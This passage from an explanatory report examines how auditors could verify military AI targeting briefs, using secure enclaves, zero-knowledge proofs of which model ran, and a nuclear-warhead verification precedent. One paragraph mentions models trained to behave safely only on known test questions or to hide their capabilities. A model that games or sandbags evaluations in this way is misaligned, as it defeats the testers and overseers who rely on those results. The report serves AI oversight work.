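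In a 2024 trial, the UK's AI safety institute and Anthropic used GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions because neither side wanted to risk real secrets yet. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in the secure enclave. Trask and colleagues cite an NVIDIA figure of less than 5% for the slowdown from using an enclave. They say computing is no longer the main burden, and that most of the effort now goes into legal work and code review.

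*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer who knows the test questions could train a model to behave safely on those questions alone, or to hide what it can do. This is another reason to keep the test secret. A supplier that never sees the 300 briefs from an acceptance test can't tune its next model to pass them.

The Google trial required more trust than the design is meant to. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services checked the chip's signature. AVERI also had to accept some proprietary Google code that nobody outside the company could fully inspect. A Pentagon test on government computers would shift the risk to the supplier, which would have to trust that nobody with physical access could extract the model's weights. That became harder to trust in October 2025, when academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that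 recovers secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves by tapping the memory with cheap equipment.

Large models are also difficult to check because they run on many chips at once. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a trustworthy report from one chip might not give auditors enough useful information. Trask and colleagues still list clusters of many machines as future work.

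Enclaves could also produce evidence about everyday use. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes an enclave for public bodies that use AI to assess grant applications. It also describes a Microsoft service whose published policy specifies the approved model, supporting software and standing instructions. An army could attach a similar signed statement to each brief. An inspector would then know that the approved version wrote the brief, without the army releasing the model.

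### Proving which model ran

A cryptographic proof can also show which model produced an output, without relying on a chip maker. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. It then attaches a proof to each output showing that those weights produced it. If the proof also reveals nothing about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

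The checker doesn't have to repeat the whole computation. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the supplier claims that multiplying tables $A$ and $B$, each with 5,000 rows and columns, gives table $C$. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications. Instead, the checker picks a random column of numbers $r$ and tests whether

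$$A(Br) = Cr$$

which takes only 75 million. If even one number in $C$ is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, because the supplier had to commit to $C$ before anyone chose $r$. Modern proofs extend such random tests to every step of the model, and zero-knowledge proofs also mask $A$, $B$ and $C$, so that the checker learns that the equation holds but not what is in the tables.

Proofs have recently become much faster. In 2025, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) demonstrated a system that can prove that GPT-2 produced a given output. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that works on a model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that it could help check whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development. The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a system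 for smaller models that handles much longer texts. The sources for the timings below include Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which measured an older system, zkLLM.

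| System | Model and parameters | Time to make the proof | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds, without a graphics chip | Solberg |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one inference | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | Infobae |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, averaged over a batch | Help Net Security |
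| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, 398 seconds for 16,384 | Solberg |

The times come from different machines. FlashProve's model also uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), so it needs less computation than its total number of parameters suggests.

Checking a FlashProve proof requires the fingerprint, the prompt, the reply and a proof file of about 19 megabytes. The check takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, but making the proof takes 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model normally. According to Infobae's summary of the technical report, the proof hides the model's weights but reveals its architecture, and the time it takes to produce a proof might also leak information about the weights.

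FlashProve is still far from being able to check targeting briefs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that Anthropic itself called the work "intermediate progress". FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens, perhaps 750 words, and the intelligence reports behind a brief could easily run to many thousands. In the main benchmark, each proof covered only one generated token, although the researchers also tested a way to check every token of a reply.

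The proof also applies to a version of the model that works entirely in whole numbers and always picks the likeliest token. Ordinary models round their calculations differently. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies written in the ordinary way matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. So a unit usually couldn't prove where last month's brief came from unless it had used the provable version to write it.

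Sable comes closer to the length a brief would need, and also covers random sampling and where the reply stops. One graphics card could prove briefs on all 212 sites from the invented target list in a little over 23 hours, at 398 seconds per brief. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, and so recommends the system for open-weight models. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5 also matches the original's first choice at only 86.3% of positions, so an army would need to test the version it planned to use.

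Methods that need less computation reveal more about the system. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the supplier commits to every intermediate number in a run, then reveals only those along one path through the network. Checking takes 12 milliseconds, but each proof exposes some of the weights, and the check might miss cheating off that path.

None of these systems lets the public verify a secret brief, because the checker has to see the prompt and the reply. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to hide the weights, the provider's own prompts and the model's reasoning, but it is the work of one independent researcher, and part of its zero-knowledge argument remains open. A cleared auditor who has both the weights and the inputs doesn't need a proof, because they can run the brief again and compare the results. This takes about as much computation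 as the first run, and the results can match exactly if the software and hardware settings are the same. Proofs are most useful when the checker is allowed to see the brief but not the model.

That would meet a need at the Pentagon, which depends on suppliers' proprietary models. Testers could record the fingerprint of the version that passed their 300-brief test, and an inspector could later confirm that the same version wrote the brief about the yard. If a supplier changed the model without saying so, it could not produce a valid proof. Proofs could also settle some of the argument over Claude's part in Maven by showing which texts a given model had written.

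However, a proof only shows which computation ran, not that the judgement was sound. If nobody gave the model the thermal image, the model would still write that the compound showed no sign of civilian use, and the proof would be valid. If Maven had ranked the Minab school by a fixed formula, a proof that it applied the formula correctly would also have been valid, even though one of the inputs was the false classification. A proof also cannot show that the commander read the brief, or that the model's stated reasons were its real ones.

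The proof software could also contain errors. Anthropic's researchers and outside collaborators wrote machine-checked proofs that the protocol works, but according to Help Net Security, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match.

### The warhead precedent

Arms-control researchers have worked on a very similar problem. An inspector wants to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real nuclear warhead, but the owner can't let the inspector learn how it is built. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, proposes comparing the object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, without producing a picture of either.

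The owner places each object in turn between a source of neutrons and a panel of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form an image of the design. To prevent this, the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count. If the genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one spot, the owner loads that detector with 700 to bring the total to 1,000. The owner does the same at every other spot, so a matching object gives about 1,000 everywhere and the inspector sees a blank panel. A fake that lets 420 neutrons through at the first spot would give 1,120 there and stand out.

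A dishonest owner might set the starting count on the fake's panel to 580, so that its total also came to 1,000. To catch this, the owner has to prepare two panels in advance, and the inspector chooses at random which panel goes with which object. If the panels have different starting counts, they will be matched with the wrong objects half the time. A cheat would go undetected in one round with probability 1/2 and in ten rounds with probability $1/2^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. The 2014 paper relied on computer simulations, and some of the same researchers later tested the idea on arrangements of metal cubes.

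This way of checking warheads is a good precedent for proving which model ran. The tested model corresponds to the genuine warhead, and the inspector learns that the model in use matches it but learns nothing about its weights. Both methods need an original that inspectors can trust. Arms inspectors could pick a warhead at random from a deployed missile, where a country is unlikely to keep fakes. Testers need to have examined the model whose fingerprint they recorded.

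The comparison with warheads does not hold for the judgement itself. Warheads of one type should all be alike, so an inspector can check one by matching it against a genuine one. There is no brief about the yard known to be correct to compare with the one the model wrote, and if there were, the commander would have used that instead. Warheads are also bulky enough for inspectors to count and seal, whereas a unit could run a second, unlogged model on a laptop.

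Warhead inspection also differs politically from domestic oversight of military AI. The United States can't show a Russian inspector its warhead designs, so the inspector has to work without them. But it can let its own inspector general read a targeting brief, and reading the brief reveals far more than verifying how it was made. Zero-knowledge methods may therefore matter more between countries, for example if two rivals agreed to use only certain models near nuclear forces and each wanted evidence that the other had complied.

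| Method | Does it get around secrecy? | Does it help explain the output? | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared reviewer with full access | Yes, for the reviewer | Partly, by changing the inputs and rerunning the model | Officials refuse access, or the public doesn't believe the reviewer |
| Tiered reports | Partly, for each audience | Only as far as the reviewer could | The short version misleads by omission |
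| Delayed release | Yes, once the information is stale | No | Officials keep postponing the date |
| Published totals | Yes, for overall accuracy | No, but they help people decide how far to trust it | Biased samples, or small groups that reveal a site |
| Daily hashes | No, but they let a later inspector detect changes to the log | No | Missing or false entries |
| Secure enclave | Yes, between supplier and tester | No | Someone breaks the hardware, or the test is poor |
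| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, for the model's weights | No, it only establishes which model ran | The inputs are false or the model's judgement is wrong |
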